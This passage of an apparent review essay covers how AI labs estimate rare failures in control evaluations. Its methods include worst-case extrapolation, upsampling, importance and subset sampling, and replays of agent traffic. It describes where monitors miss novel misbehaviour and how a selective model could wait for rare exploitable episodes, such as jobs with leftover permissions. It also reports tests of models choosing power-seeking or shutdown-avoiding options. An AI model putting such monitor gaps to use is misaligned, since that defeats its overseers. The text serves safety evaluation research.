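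There is little evidence that the audit would notice every behaviour that appears 10 times. The team found that it would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that was a single, fairly common behaviour that they already knew about. The GPT-5.5 system card reports a harder test of OpenAI's monitor for coding agents. Researchers removed one category of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions, to simulate misbehaviour that nobody had thought of. The monitor still rated 95% of the level 3 cases as level 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half of them as level 3. Human reviewers mainly read cases at levels 3 and 4, so they could have missed most of these. OpenAI said it was developing further stages of monitoring to pick out unusual cases at lower levels.

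### Using replays to find rare opportunities

Williams and colleagues say their method is not designed for very rare failures. In their example, a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. At a billion conversations a day, it would happen about 100 times daily. They suggest sampling more of the conversations in which misbehaviour is likely and correcting the estimates afterwards.

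More traffic would solve only part of the problem. Suppose the chart job with leftover permissions is in the log and the laboratory replays it. The original agent fixed the date format without trying to change a file outside its folder. If the new model tries to do so, the original run contains no response for the simulator to copy. The simulator may well return the usual refusal, since the database of past calls would suggest one. The replayed job would then be an ordinary chart job, without the rare opportunity. To avoid this, the laboratory would have to record each job's permissions when the job runs and give that record to the simulator.

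Replaying only one response also misses opportunities that a model creates for itself. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. That is reassuring about average rates in chats, but an agent that works all day may gain access to a system in the morning and have a chance to misuse it in the afternoon. If the old agent never gained that access, a replay that starts from the old agent's afternoon work will not include that chance.

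Even so, replays could considerably improve control evaluations. A laboratory could let a red team take over from recorded points in real jobs, with simulated tools and working copies of the safeguards. It would then measure exploitability on the work its agents actually do. Williams and colleagues did not try this. It would need a simulator that correctly predicts whether a harmful action would have succeeded, which is a stricter requirement than producing responses that look real.

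Replayed traffic cannot include situations that did not exist when it was recorded. If a laboratory releases a new model and also lets its agents start jobs across the whole computing cluster for the first time, the old conversations will not show what agents do with that permission. Williams and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence that the method can handle a sudden change in model capabilities. A laboratory could first give the new permission to a small group of users and replay their traffic, but if the group produced only 10,000 jobs, an opportunity that occurs once in 100,000 jobs would have about a 90% chance of being absent.

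## Forecasting the worst deployment case from the highest test scores

Recording only whether a test passes or fails discards useful information. If the red team's attack has almost no chance of working on one task and a one-in-ten chance on another, a single attempt at each will probably count both as passes. Jones and colleagues proposed measuring how close each test comes to failure, then extrapolating from the nearest misses to the worst case in a much larger deployment. They tried this on language models' own bad behaviour, with deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test set. The laboratory with 2,000 tasks and 2 million episodes would also need to extrapolate by a factor of a thousand.

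### Fitting a line to the near misses

The method starts with a set of queries and a behaviour to avoid. For each query, p is the chance that the model's response shows the behaviour. A query that the model refuses almost every time can still have a p of one in a million. If the behaviour is a particular piece of text, evaluators can calculate p directly, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Otherwise they have to sample many responses and count how many show the behaviour.

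The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Convert each p into a risk score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A higher p gives a higher score, and the scale has no upper limit, so the forecast can never imply a probability above 100%.
2. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the rarity of each from its rank. The i-th highest of m scores counts as a level that a share S = i/(m + 1) of queries reach.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of rarity: ln S ≈ aψ + b, where a is negative.
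4. Extend the line to a rarity of one in n, the size of the deployment. This gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, which converts back to p = exp(−e^(−ψ)).

A straight line on this scale means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the queries become ten times rarer. Suppose that the worst 1% of tasks reach a failure probability of one in a million, and the worst 0.1% reach one in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third in one tenfold step. If it keeps falling at that rate, the forecast is:

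| Rarity of the task | −ln p | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.7 | 6.5% |

The forecast for the worst task in a million is about 6.5%, even though an evaluator who had attacked each of 1,000 tasks once would almost certainly have seen no failure. The forecast is also sensitive to the measurements. If the worst 0.1% of tasks had reached one in 20,000 instead of one in 10,000, it would be 2.6%, and if they had reached one in 5,000, it would be about 14%. Fitting the line to ten scores instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

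### Why the line might be straight

Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest of many random values, gives some reason to expect a straight line. Averages of many independent values tend towards a normal distribution, more or less whatever distribution the values come from. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem is a similar result for maxima. If the distribution of the largest of n values, suitably rescaled, settles into a stable shape as n grows, that shape must belong to one of three families.

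Jones and colleagues assume the family called the Gumbel distribution. Under it, the chance that a value exceeds x is

1 − exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/β)),

where μ and β set the location and the spread. When x is large, the inner exponential is tiny, and the whole expression is very close to e^(−(x−μ)/β). Its logarithm is −x/β + μ/β, which is a straight line in x. The tail of the individual scores has the same straight shape if their maximum tends towards a Gumbel distribution.

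The theorem does not determine which of the three families applies. To choose one, Jones and colleagues draw an analogy with language model training. A model's loss, the average of −ln p over the words it has to predict, tends to fall along a predictable curve as developers use more computing power. Looking for the worst of n queries is also a kind of optimisation, so −ln p for the worst query might fall along a similar curve as n grows. The analogy only motivates the method, and support for the method comes mainly from experiments.

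### How accurate the forecasts were

The first experiments concerned misuse. A model wrote 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, and the researchers calculated the chance that several Claude models would give a particular harmful answer to each query. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how high that chance would be for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the test scores and extrapolated.

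Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all settings the share was 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with a factor of about 250 for the bell curve. If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most forecasts were thus fairly good, but some were useless. (The true probabilities were tiny, so even large factors meant small differences in absolute terms.)

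A forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a query would cross a high threshold, such as a 50% chance of producing a harmful keyword, from test sets in which the behaviour had not appeared. These forecasts were off by a factor of about 6 on average. Forecasts using the bell curve were off by a factor of several thousand, because a modest error in the height of the tail causes an enormous error in the number of queries that cross a fixed threshold.

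A smaller experiment came closer to real misuse. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each query and checked whether they contained useful information, instead of calculating the probability of one fixed answer. The forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 when the highest probability in the test set was used as the forecast.

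In the second set of experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 107 multiple-choice questions, each with one option in which the model sought power, protected itself from shutdown, or moved its weights or other important information elsewhere. The experiments used about 100,000 different system prompts, the standing instructions that turn a model into, say, a sales or medical assistant. The forecasts of the highest chance of a misaligned choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve, and about 24% of them were too low.

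The advantage was smaller in the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test set had made the misaligned option the more likely one. In those cases, the average error rose to 14 points, compared with 18 for the bell curve. When the researchers averaged over ten questions at a time, the two methods did about equally well.

All these results assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries will often represent future ones, but acknowledge that people may use a new model in new settings and that adversaries may adapt to it. They could check their forecasts only against deployments small enough to simulate, though they think the line could extend to billions of queries. They compare the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict the temperature deeper down.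 The analogy also suggests a weakness, since shallow measurements would not reveal a hot spring on the lake bed.

### Three sources of error

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out mathematically where such forecasts go wrong. For the highest score in deployment,

forecast − actual ≈ T + C − G,

where T is sampling noise, C comes from curvature in the tail, and G comes from a rare kind of task that the test set lacks.

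The noise has the same distribution for every model, apart from its scale. Its average is not zero, because the method treats the highest of 2,000 scores as a one-in-2,001 event, but on a logarithmic scale it is usually somewhat rarer. The fitted line therefore tends to rise too fast. Even if the tail were perfectly straight, the average forecast for 2 million episodes, extrapolated a thousandfold from ten scores, would match the worst case expected in about 19 million episodes.

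This bias probably helps explain why most of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too high. Schwarzer and Niekum warn against relying on it as a safety margin, because its size depends on the length of the extrapolation and the shape of the tail. They derive corrections that remove the bias exactly for a straight tail. The random scatter remains, because ten scores contain limited information.

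Curvature makes the forecast too high if high scores become rare faster than the line implies, and too low if they become rare more slowly. A developer can sometimes reduce this error by fitting a more flexible curve, though this adds noise to the forecast.

The third error can only push the forecast down. Suppose that a kind of task makes up a share ε of the distribution and has much higher scores than everything else. The chance that it is absent from m test tasks but present among n deployment tasks is

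(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^n].

For 2,000 test tasks and 2 million episodes, this gives:

| Frequency of the rare kind | Chance that the suite misses it and deployment contains it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 82% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 1 million | 86% |
| 1 in 10 million | 18% |

When this happens, all ten of the highest test scores come from common kinds of task. The line may describe those tasks perfectly without predicting scores on the rare kind. Using 50 scores instead of ten doesn't help, and neither does a more flexible curve. Correcting the forecast by its average error on earlier task sets can allow for a typical gap, but it can't identify which new task sets have one. The Good–Turing estimate may show that a suite has missed many types of task, but not how high their scores are.

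### Forecasts on real prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum then tested the method on real user prompts. They used 85,601 messages from toxic conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats, and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They did this for eleven open models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and repeated each forecast 200 times with random draws of 44 test prompts.

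For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecasts were worst, the true probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast. These figures are deliberately unfavourable, because they use only that size and a very small test set. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast. The best and worst results both came from Google's Gemma 3 family, at 1 billion and 27 billion parameters.

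Forecasts on real data can also be too high. With 5,000 test prompts and 50,000 deployment prompts, the average forecast was too high for four of five other scores, including response length and a toxicity rating. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that three of these scores approach a ceiling, while the line continues past it. One of them closely resembled the offensive-word score, and its average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 25,000. A laboratory therefore cannot assume that the error will have the same direction at different scales.

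### Distributions that look alike

The forecasts also depend on test and deployment tasks coming from the same distribution, and an ordinary comparison of the two may not reveal a dangerous difference. Suppose the distributions are identical except that one deployment episode in a million is of a new, highly exploitable kind. The laboratory should expect two such episodes in a deployment of 2 million.

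This change would barely affect standard measures of the distance between distributions. Schwarzer and Niekum prove a general version of this for the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Wasserstein distance. If the deployment is large enough, two distributions can be arbitrarily close by either measure and still have an arbitrarily large gap in the worst case. Both measures average over the whole distribution, so a difference confined to a few episodes in a million has little effect on either.

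A limit on the tail itself would be more useful. If every high level of risk is at most ρ times as common in deployment as in the test distribution, evaluators can allow for the difference by forecasting for ρ times as many episodes. With ρ = 10, the laboratory would extend its line to 20 million episodes instead of 2 million. The forecast would still have the usual errors from noise and curvature. No value of ρ is large enough for episodes whose risk levels never occur in the test distribution.

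### Training a model to be predictable

If scores on common tasks carry little information about scores on rare ones, a better forecasting method can't make up for the missing information. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

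A model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In an early experiment with a model instructed never to reveal a password, training for predictability alone cut the squared forecast error from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore ignores any part of an update that would reduce forecast error by raising a risk score.

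With this restriction, training reduced the squared error in the password game by a factor of about 60, making a typical error nearly eight times smaller. It also made the model far less likely to reveal the password. Ordinary training to keep the password secret reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6, as did correcting the forecasts without changing the model. The researchers designed the task so that a rare, more effective kind of prompt was usually missing from the 44 test prompts but present among the 891 in deployment.

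The second setting was a simple grid in which an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding traps. The risk score was how far the agent's expected result fell short of the best possible one. Training for predictability reduced the forecasts' squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training for better results. After a correction to the forecasts, the factor was 52 for predictability training and 26 for ordinary training. The forecasts still improved in a further experiment that used scores estimated from sampled runs of the agent, as evaluators of more complicated agents would have to do.

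The first attempts on the WildChat prompts made the forecasts much more accurate, but the models stopped giving usable replies. Schwarzer and Niekum found that most of the replies they checked consisted of asterisks, and they do not count these runs as evidence for their method. A version designed to change the model as little as possible kept the replies normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

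These experiments used language models of at most 8 billion parameters and mostly artificial tasks. The training needs scores for as many tasks as the simulated deployment contains, so a developer has to run the large test at least once. That is worthwhile if later forecasts can use small test sets. But Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method only on new task sets of the same kinds used in training, so there is little reason to expect it to straighten the tail for a kind of situation left out of training.

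### Applying the forecast to control evaluations

Neither Jones and colleagues nor Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on a control evaluation, so we can only infer how well it would work there. The natural risk score is each task's exploitability, estimated from the red team's success rate on that task. The method would then forecast the exploitability of the most exploitable episode in deployment, the one a selective model would choose to attack.

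Take again the two laboratories with an average exploitability of 1%, where highly exploitable episodes are rarer at the first than at the second. Leaving sampling noise aside, the ten highest scores from a suite of 2,000 would give the forecasts in the first two rows:

| Laboratory | Typical highest score in the suite | Forecast for 2 million episodes | Actual worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8% | 18% | about 15% |
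| Second | 27% | 75% | over 90% |
| First, with occasional leftover permissions | 8% | 18% | 90% |

For the first two laboratories, the forecast estimates the worst case much better than the highest score in the suite does. It distinguishes a laboratory whose worst case is tolerable from one where some attacks are almost certain to work. The third row adds the chart job with leftover permissions. This job comes up once in 100,000 episodes, so the suite will almost certainly miss it, and the forecast stays at 18%. The laboratory would have to test about a million random tasks for such jobs to make up all ten of the highest scores, which would defeat the purpose of forecasting.

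The highest test scores can warn of the worst deployment case when exploitability rises gradually towards it. Suppose most jobs can reach one folder, a few can reach ten, and fewer still can reach a whole project. The suite will contain some of the intermediate cases, and exploitability will rise through them towards the rare job that can reach everything. But if a storage migration expands a job's access from one folder to the whole laboratory in a single step, the scores will show no rise beforehand.

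A laboratory could instead score how likely the model itself is to attempt harm, as Jones and colleagues did with misaligned choices. These scores would poorly predict a selective model's attacks, because the ten highest in the suite would come from unrelated mistakes, and extrapolating from them would forecast more mistakes. Exploitability avoids this particular problem because the red team supplies the attacks, provided the team attacks about as well as the model could.

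Measuring exploitability precisely would require running each attack many times, because evaluators can't read a long attack's success rate directly from a model's word probabilities. If each of 2,000 tasks takes 20 minutes, 20 attacks on each would use about 13,000 hours of agent time, and an attack that works 1% of the time would still usually show no successes. Jones and colleagues suggest sampling less from queries that are unlikely to score among the highest. Evaluators could also use a continuous substitute, such as how close a monitor came to missing the attack, but the forecast's accuracy would then depend on how well that measure tracks real success.

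Training the model to be predictable would probably help less in this setting, because the shape of the tail depends mainly on the safeguards and permissions. A laboratory would have to change those. For instance, if permissions expired at the end of every session, the jump from one folder to the whole laboratory would disappear.

A laboratory could check the method on its own work before relying on it. If it could score 200,000 replayed jobs, it could forecast the worst of them from random samples of 2,000 and see how often the forecasts were too low. This would reveal errors caused by noise and curvature over a hundredfold extrapolation, and by any rare kind of job in the record. But a kind of job that occurs once in 100,000 would have a 14% chance of not appearing among the 200,000.

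## Testing risky situations more often than they occur

Evaluators who have some idea of what makes a job risky can upsample, deliberately including more risky jobs in the suite than a random sample would contain. The suite then no longer resembles deployment, so they have to correct its results before using them to estimate how often attacks would succeed in deployment.

### Correcting for the extra tests

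In stratified sampling, evaluators divide deployment into groups, choose how many tasks to take from each group, and draw those tasks at random within it. With d again a group's share of deployment and s its share of the suite, each result counts d/s times:

estimated failure rate = (1/m) × Σ [d(xᵢ)/s(xᵢ)] × f(xᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is 1 if the attack on task i succeeds and 0 if it fails. If evaluators test a group ten times as often as it occurs, each success in it counts as a tenth of a success. The estimate is right on average, because a group appears with frequency s and counts d/s each time, and s × d/s = d.

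Suppose that 0.1% of the laboratory's episodes give the agent high access, meaning it can change files well beyond its own task. A deployment of 2 million episodes then has 2,000 high-access episodes and 1,998,000 ordinary ones. A suite of 2,000 tasks in the same proportions contains about 2 high-access tasks. If the evaluators split the suite evenly instead, it contains 1,000 high-access tasks. To match the deployment's proportions, they then weight each high-access result by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 and each ordinary result by 0.999/0.5 = 1.998.

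If every attack fails, the rule of three (or its exact version, for the group with only two tests) gives these upper bounds for each group:

| | Proportional suite | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| High-access tests | 2 | 1,000 |
| Possible openings in 2,000 high-access episodes | about 1,550 | 6 |
| Ordinary tests | 1,998 | 1,000 |
| Possible openings in 1,998,000 ordinary episodes | 3,000 | 5,994 |

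Splitting the tests evenly gives a much lower bound for high-access episodes. But it halves the number of ordinary tests, which doubles the bound for ordinary episodes and nearly doubles the bound for deployment as a whole. Upsampling therefore lowers the overall bound only if the laboratory has other evidence that ordinary episodes are harmless. For example, if engineers can verify from the permissions software that an agent confined to one folder cannot do serious harm, only the high-access bound of 6 remains.

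The chance of testing a chart job with leftover permissions depends heavily on how the laboratory sorts its episodes. There are 20 such jobs among the 2 million episodes, and they make up 1% of the high-access group if evaluators sort jobs by the permissions each job actually had. Drawing 1,000 high-access tasks at random from real jobs would then yield about ten of these chart jobs, even if nobody has thought about storage migrations. If evaluators instead sort by the permissions a chart job is supposed to have, all 20 end up in the ordinary group, and the suite has only about a 1% chance of including one.

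Using many small groups also makes the failure rate in each group less certain. If the evaluators divide 2,000 tasks among 100 groups, each group gets 20, and seeing no failures in 20 tasks is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 14% in that group.

### Averages and worst groups

Now suppose that some attacks succeed: 10 of the 1,000 on ordinary tasks and 500 of the 1,000 on high-access tasks. The raw failure rate is 25.5%, but this describes only the suite. The weighted average is

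0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 50% ≈ 1.05%.

The weighted average is the right measure for a model that fails at random, but a model that chooses when to fail should be judged by its failure rate in the worst group, which is 50%.

Even 50% may be too low, because it is an average over the group. If attacks on the chart jobs succeed 90% of the time, a selective model would wait for one of those. Upsampling also helps here, since a red team that chooses its own targets now has about ten chart jobs available.

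Estimating the weighted average and estimating the high-access failure rate require different test suites. To estimate the average as precisely as possible, evaluators should test each group in proportion to d × √(p(1 − p)), where d is the group's share of deployment and p is its failure rate. In this example, about 10 of the 2,000 tasks would be high-access. But 10 tasks would leave a margin of error of roughly 30 percentage points on the high-access failure rate, compared with 3 points for 1,000 tasks. A laboratory worried about a selective model should therefore run more high-access tasks and accept a less precise average.

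Evaluators can also measure the worst group's failure rate without knowing how common the group is. If the laboratory's logs are wrong and high access occurs in 0.5% of episodes rather than 0.1%, the true weighted average is about 1.25% instead of 1.05%. The failure rate in the high-access group is still 50%, though a selective model would have five times as many chances to use that access.

### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

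Some failures are rare even in one fully specified situation, because a language model's output is partly random. Evaluators can estimate how often these failures occur with importance sampling. They sample from a distribution that makes the failure more common, then multiply each result by the output's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) first measured how much a test can miss by taking only one answer per request. It tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. Across 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

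Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive. Angell and colleagues therefore made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with harmful answers. They sampled from the unsafe version and gave each harmful answer the weight

P(answer from the original model) / P(answer from the unsafe model).

If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The resulting estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The direct estimates used 10,000 samples per request, so they could not check probabilities much lower than 1 in 10,000. The comparison also left out requests for which direct sampling had found no harmful answer.

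The estimates depended heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase the requests without trying to make them more effective, and some of the probabilities changed by several orders of magnitude. One rephrasing raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 7 million (far below the range they could check) to about 1 in 700. Evaluators who test one version of a risky task thoroughly may therefore learn little about another version.

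Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that do not reason at length before answering. Longer tasks are harder because the weight of a whole answer is the product of the weights of all its words. If the unsafe version's probability for each word differs from the original's by 1%, always in the same direction, the difference grows to a factor of about 21,000 after 1,000 words, and an agent that works all day writes far more than that. A few samples with very large weights can then dominate the estimate.

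Their method also needs examples of the failure to make the unsafe version. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, avoid this by training a copy of the model to make a chosen event more common, while limiting how far the copy drifts from the original. They tested over 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose probabilities they could establish independently. For the appearance of particular words, with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the new method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, after accounting for training.

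Those estimates were still rough. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, the 95th-percentile error averaged a factor of about 16. That may be enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million. But the larger of the two models had only about 2.6 billion parameters, and the appearance of a word is much simpler than an agent's sabotage.

A laboratory could in principle use its red-team model as the unsafe version to estimate how often the deployed model would attempt the same attacks. Nobody in these studies tried this. It would require stable weights over very long episodes, and it would miss any attack that the red team never makes.

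### Reaching a rare failure in steps

Evaluators can also reach a rare failure through a series of more common events. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) do this within a single response, without using an unsafe model. They start many responses to the same prompt, pause them partway, and group them by how likely they seem to end in failure. They then continue the same number from each group, copying some responses and dropping others.

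Suppose 96 of 100 unfinished responses look harmless and 4 look worrying. Each starts with a weight of 0.01. The evaluators run 50 continuations from each group, so each continuation of a harmless-looking response has a weight of 0.96/50 = 0.0192, and each continuation of a worrying one has a weight of 0.04/50 = 0.0008. To estimate the failure rate, they add up the weights of the responses that failed. Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average however the evaluators sort the responses, though poor sorting makes it less precise. To use the method on an agent, a laboratory would have to copy the agent's whole environment at each pause.

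Subset simulation, an older engineering method, applies a similar idea to the choice of situations. It needs a risk score for every test, and it works as follows:

1. Evaluators run 1,000 random tests and keep the 100 with the highest scores.
2. They make small random changes to those 100 to produce 900 more tests. If a change takes the score below the lowest of the 100, they discard it and count the previous test again.
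3. They keep the top 100 of the new set and repeat until enough tests reach the failure level.

Each round reaches situations about ten times rarer than the last. If 335 of the 1,000 tests end in failure after three rounds of changes, the estimated probability of failure is 0.1³ × 0.335 = 0.0335%.

These figures come from *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), in which Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues built a system called RareTrap to apply subset simulation to language models. They studied two failures that waste computing power: responses of at least 20,000 tokens (pieces of words) and responses that repeat themselves almost completely. They tested ten open models on both failures, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on length only. For Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the score needed to stay in the set rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118, before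 the final step to 20,000. The whole run took 3,700 tests. Direct sampling with the same number of prompts would have produced about one response of at least 20,000 tokens.

RareTrap draws random numbers and uses a language model's vocabulary to turn them into 40-token prompts, rather than using messages from users. In the tests of Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts. Eshra and colleagues found that building the prompts from a different model's vocabulary could change an estimate by a factor of up to about 100. For one of Nvidia's Nemotron models, the estimated chance of a 20,000-token response fell from 54.5% to 0.93%.

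Both estimates could be correct because they refer to different distributions of prompts. Eshra and colleagues therefore use their figures to compare models under the same conditions, not as deployment rates. A laboratory that wants a deployment rate needs a good record of its own task distribution, and a more sophisticated sampling method can't make up for a bad record.

The researchers compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four of their settings, running RareTrap five times in each. In all four, the average of the five runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. The researchers claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that these checks covered. Their main results go no lower than about 1 in 4,000, so they give little evidence about an opportunity that occurs once in 100,000 episodes.

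Subset simulation also needs a score that rises as a run approaches failure. Yang and colleagues note that many failures, such as an agent deleting important data, are binary. The ideal score would be the chance that an unfinished run will end in failure, but anyone who could calculate that would already know the failure probability the method is meant to estimate. The chart job has the same problem, because its exploitability rises in a single step when the permissions change.

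### Sampling compared with extrapolation

Sampling methods have to produce a failure before they can estimate how common it is. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared importance sampling with an alternative that does not. Their alternative, activation extrapolation, looks at a model's internal state on ordinary inputs and estimates how often that state would produce the failure. (The line-fitting forecasts described earlier extrapolate from test scores instead.)

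The experiments used three very small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight distributions of random text. The "failure" was the model choosing a particular token next. The selected tokens had true probabilities between 1 in 1 billion and 1 in 100,000, measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for direct sampling to find most of these events even once.

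The better of the two extrapolation methods splits each internal state into two parts and assumes the parts vary independently. It can then combine every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both versions of importance sampling were still more accurate on average. The simpler extrapolation method, based on a bell curve, was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token.

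Before scoring each method, Wu and Hilton adjusted its estimates with a formula fitted to known probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that evaluators would not have those probabilities in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often found no input that triggered the rarest tokens and gave an estimate of zero. Extrapolation avoided the zeros but tended to overestimate rare events.

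Parulekar and Liu also developed a stepwise method that works on the model's internal states. When overestimates and underestimates were about equally bad, it beat extrapolation on two of the three models and nearly tied on the other. When underestimates were much worse, extrapolation could do better because it usually overestimated. A laboratory deciding whether to give agents wider access would probably prefer an overestimate to an underestimate, though it might then restrict useful work needlessly.

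There are also failures that no search can find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody knows how to reverse. Finding an input that produces one particular code is practically impossible, so importance sampling would estimate its probability as zero. But that probability is easy to calculate by treating the codes as random. Their results therefore favour sampling for failures that evaluators can find, while extrapolation may still be useful for those they can't.

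### A precise estimate that is eleven times too low

Sampling that finds one kind of failure but misses another is more dangerous than sampling that finds none, because an estimate of zero is at least a sign that something may have gone wrong.

Suppose that attacks succeed in two kinds of episode. One kind occurs once in a million episodes, and the evaluators know about it. The other, the chart job with leftover permissions, occurs once in 100,000, and they don't. (For simplicity, say that attacks always succeed in both.) The evaluators run 1,000 tests and draw half of them from the kind they know. All 500 of those attacks succeed, each with a weight of 0.000001/0.5, or 2 in a million. The estimated failure rate is

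500/1,000 × 2/1,000,000 = 1 in a million,

with an apparent standard error of about 3%. The true rate is 11 in a million. The laboratory expects 2 openings in its deployment of 2 million episodes, but there will be about 22.

Giving the suite a small chance of including the chart job would make little difference. Suppose each test had a 1 in 10 million chance of being a chart job, which would give that job a weight of 100. The job would not appear in 9,999 of 10,000 evaluations, and their estimates would be eleven times too low. In the remaining one, a single chart job would push the estimate up to about 10%. The average over all the evaluations is exactly right, but a laboratory normally runs only one.

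*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) analyses this error for self-driving cars. In its simplest case, a random quantity X follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the system fails if X is above γ or below −kγ. The evaluators know only about the upper failure region, so they centre their sampling on γ. With γ = 4.75 and k = 0.9, the upper region has a probability of about 1 in 1,000,000 and the lower region about 1 in 100,000, much as in the example above. The lower region lies nine standard deviations from that centre, so the evaluators will almost never sample from it. Arief and colleagues prove that the estimate will settle near the probability of the upper region alone, while the usual measure of error can look acceptable.

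The same thing happened in their experiments when an algorithm chose where to sample. They tested several methods on a two-dimensional problem with two separate failure regions. The cross-entropy method, which repeatedly moves the sampling towards the failures it has found, located only one region when they limited it to a single bell curve. Its estimates were about 50% too low, although their apparent error was often below 5%. A stepwise method similar to subset simulation gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. Angell and colleagues use a version of the cross-entropy method to choose their unsafe model, so their version could in principle have the same weakness.

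*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the work, stresses that finding more failures does not by itself improve the estimate. A red team that succeeds hundreds of times in one kind of episode may have measured that kind well but learned nothing about the others.

Their remedy is to aim for an upper bound instead of an exact estimate. They assume that if the system fails in some situation, it also fails in every situation more extreme in all respects. A system that passes a test would therefore pass in all milder situations, so evaluators can rule those out and treat everything else as a possible failure. The remaining region contains all the real failures, usually along with some harmless situations. A neural network simplifies the region's boundary without excluding any of it, and the evaluators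 then sample around the most likely point in each part.

Arief and colleagues tried this on a simulated car following another car for 60 seconds, while the driver in front accelerated and braked at random. Direct sampling with 10,000 runs produced no crashes. The simpler sampling methods gave stable estimates of the crash rate, but other methods gave higher ones, which suggests that the stable ones were too low. In one setting, they calculate that 1,000 runs of their method, taking about 400 seconds, would be enough to check whether the crash rate was below 1 in 100 million, while direct sampling would take 3.7 months.

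For a laboratory's agents, a milder situation might be one with fewer permissions, fewer tools and less time. If the red team fails with access to a whole project, it would probably also fail with access to one folder in it. If the evaluators have tested nothing wider than a project, under this approach they would count the 20 chart jobs as possible openings, because those jobs have access to the whole laboratory, which is wider than in any test the safeguards have passed. They could identify these jobs only if the logs record permissions. The laboratory could then test the jobs or remove the permissions.

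But the assumption could fail in a control evaluation. If a human reviews every job with very wide permissions but not the jobs just below the cutoff for review, the jobs with less access may be easier to exploit. The red team's attacks also succeed only some of the time, so one failed attack doesn't show that the safeguards would stop the next one.

### The danger of provoking failures

Schwarzer and Niekum raise a different objection, that importance sampling and stepwise methods work by causing many failures, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe, even during an evaluation. They chose to study extrapolation for this reason.

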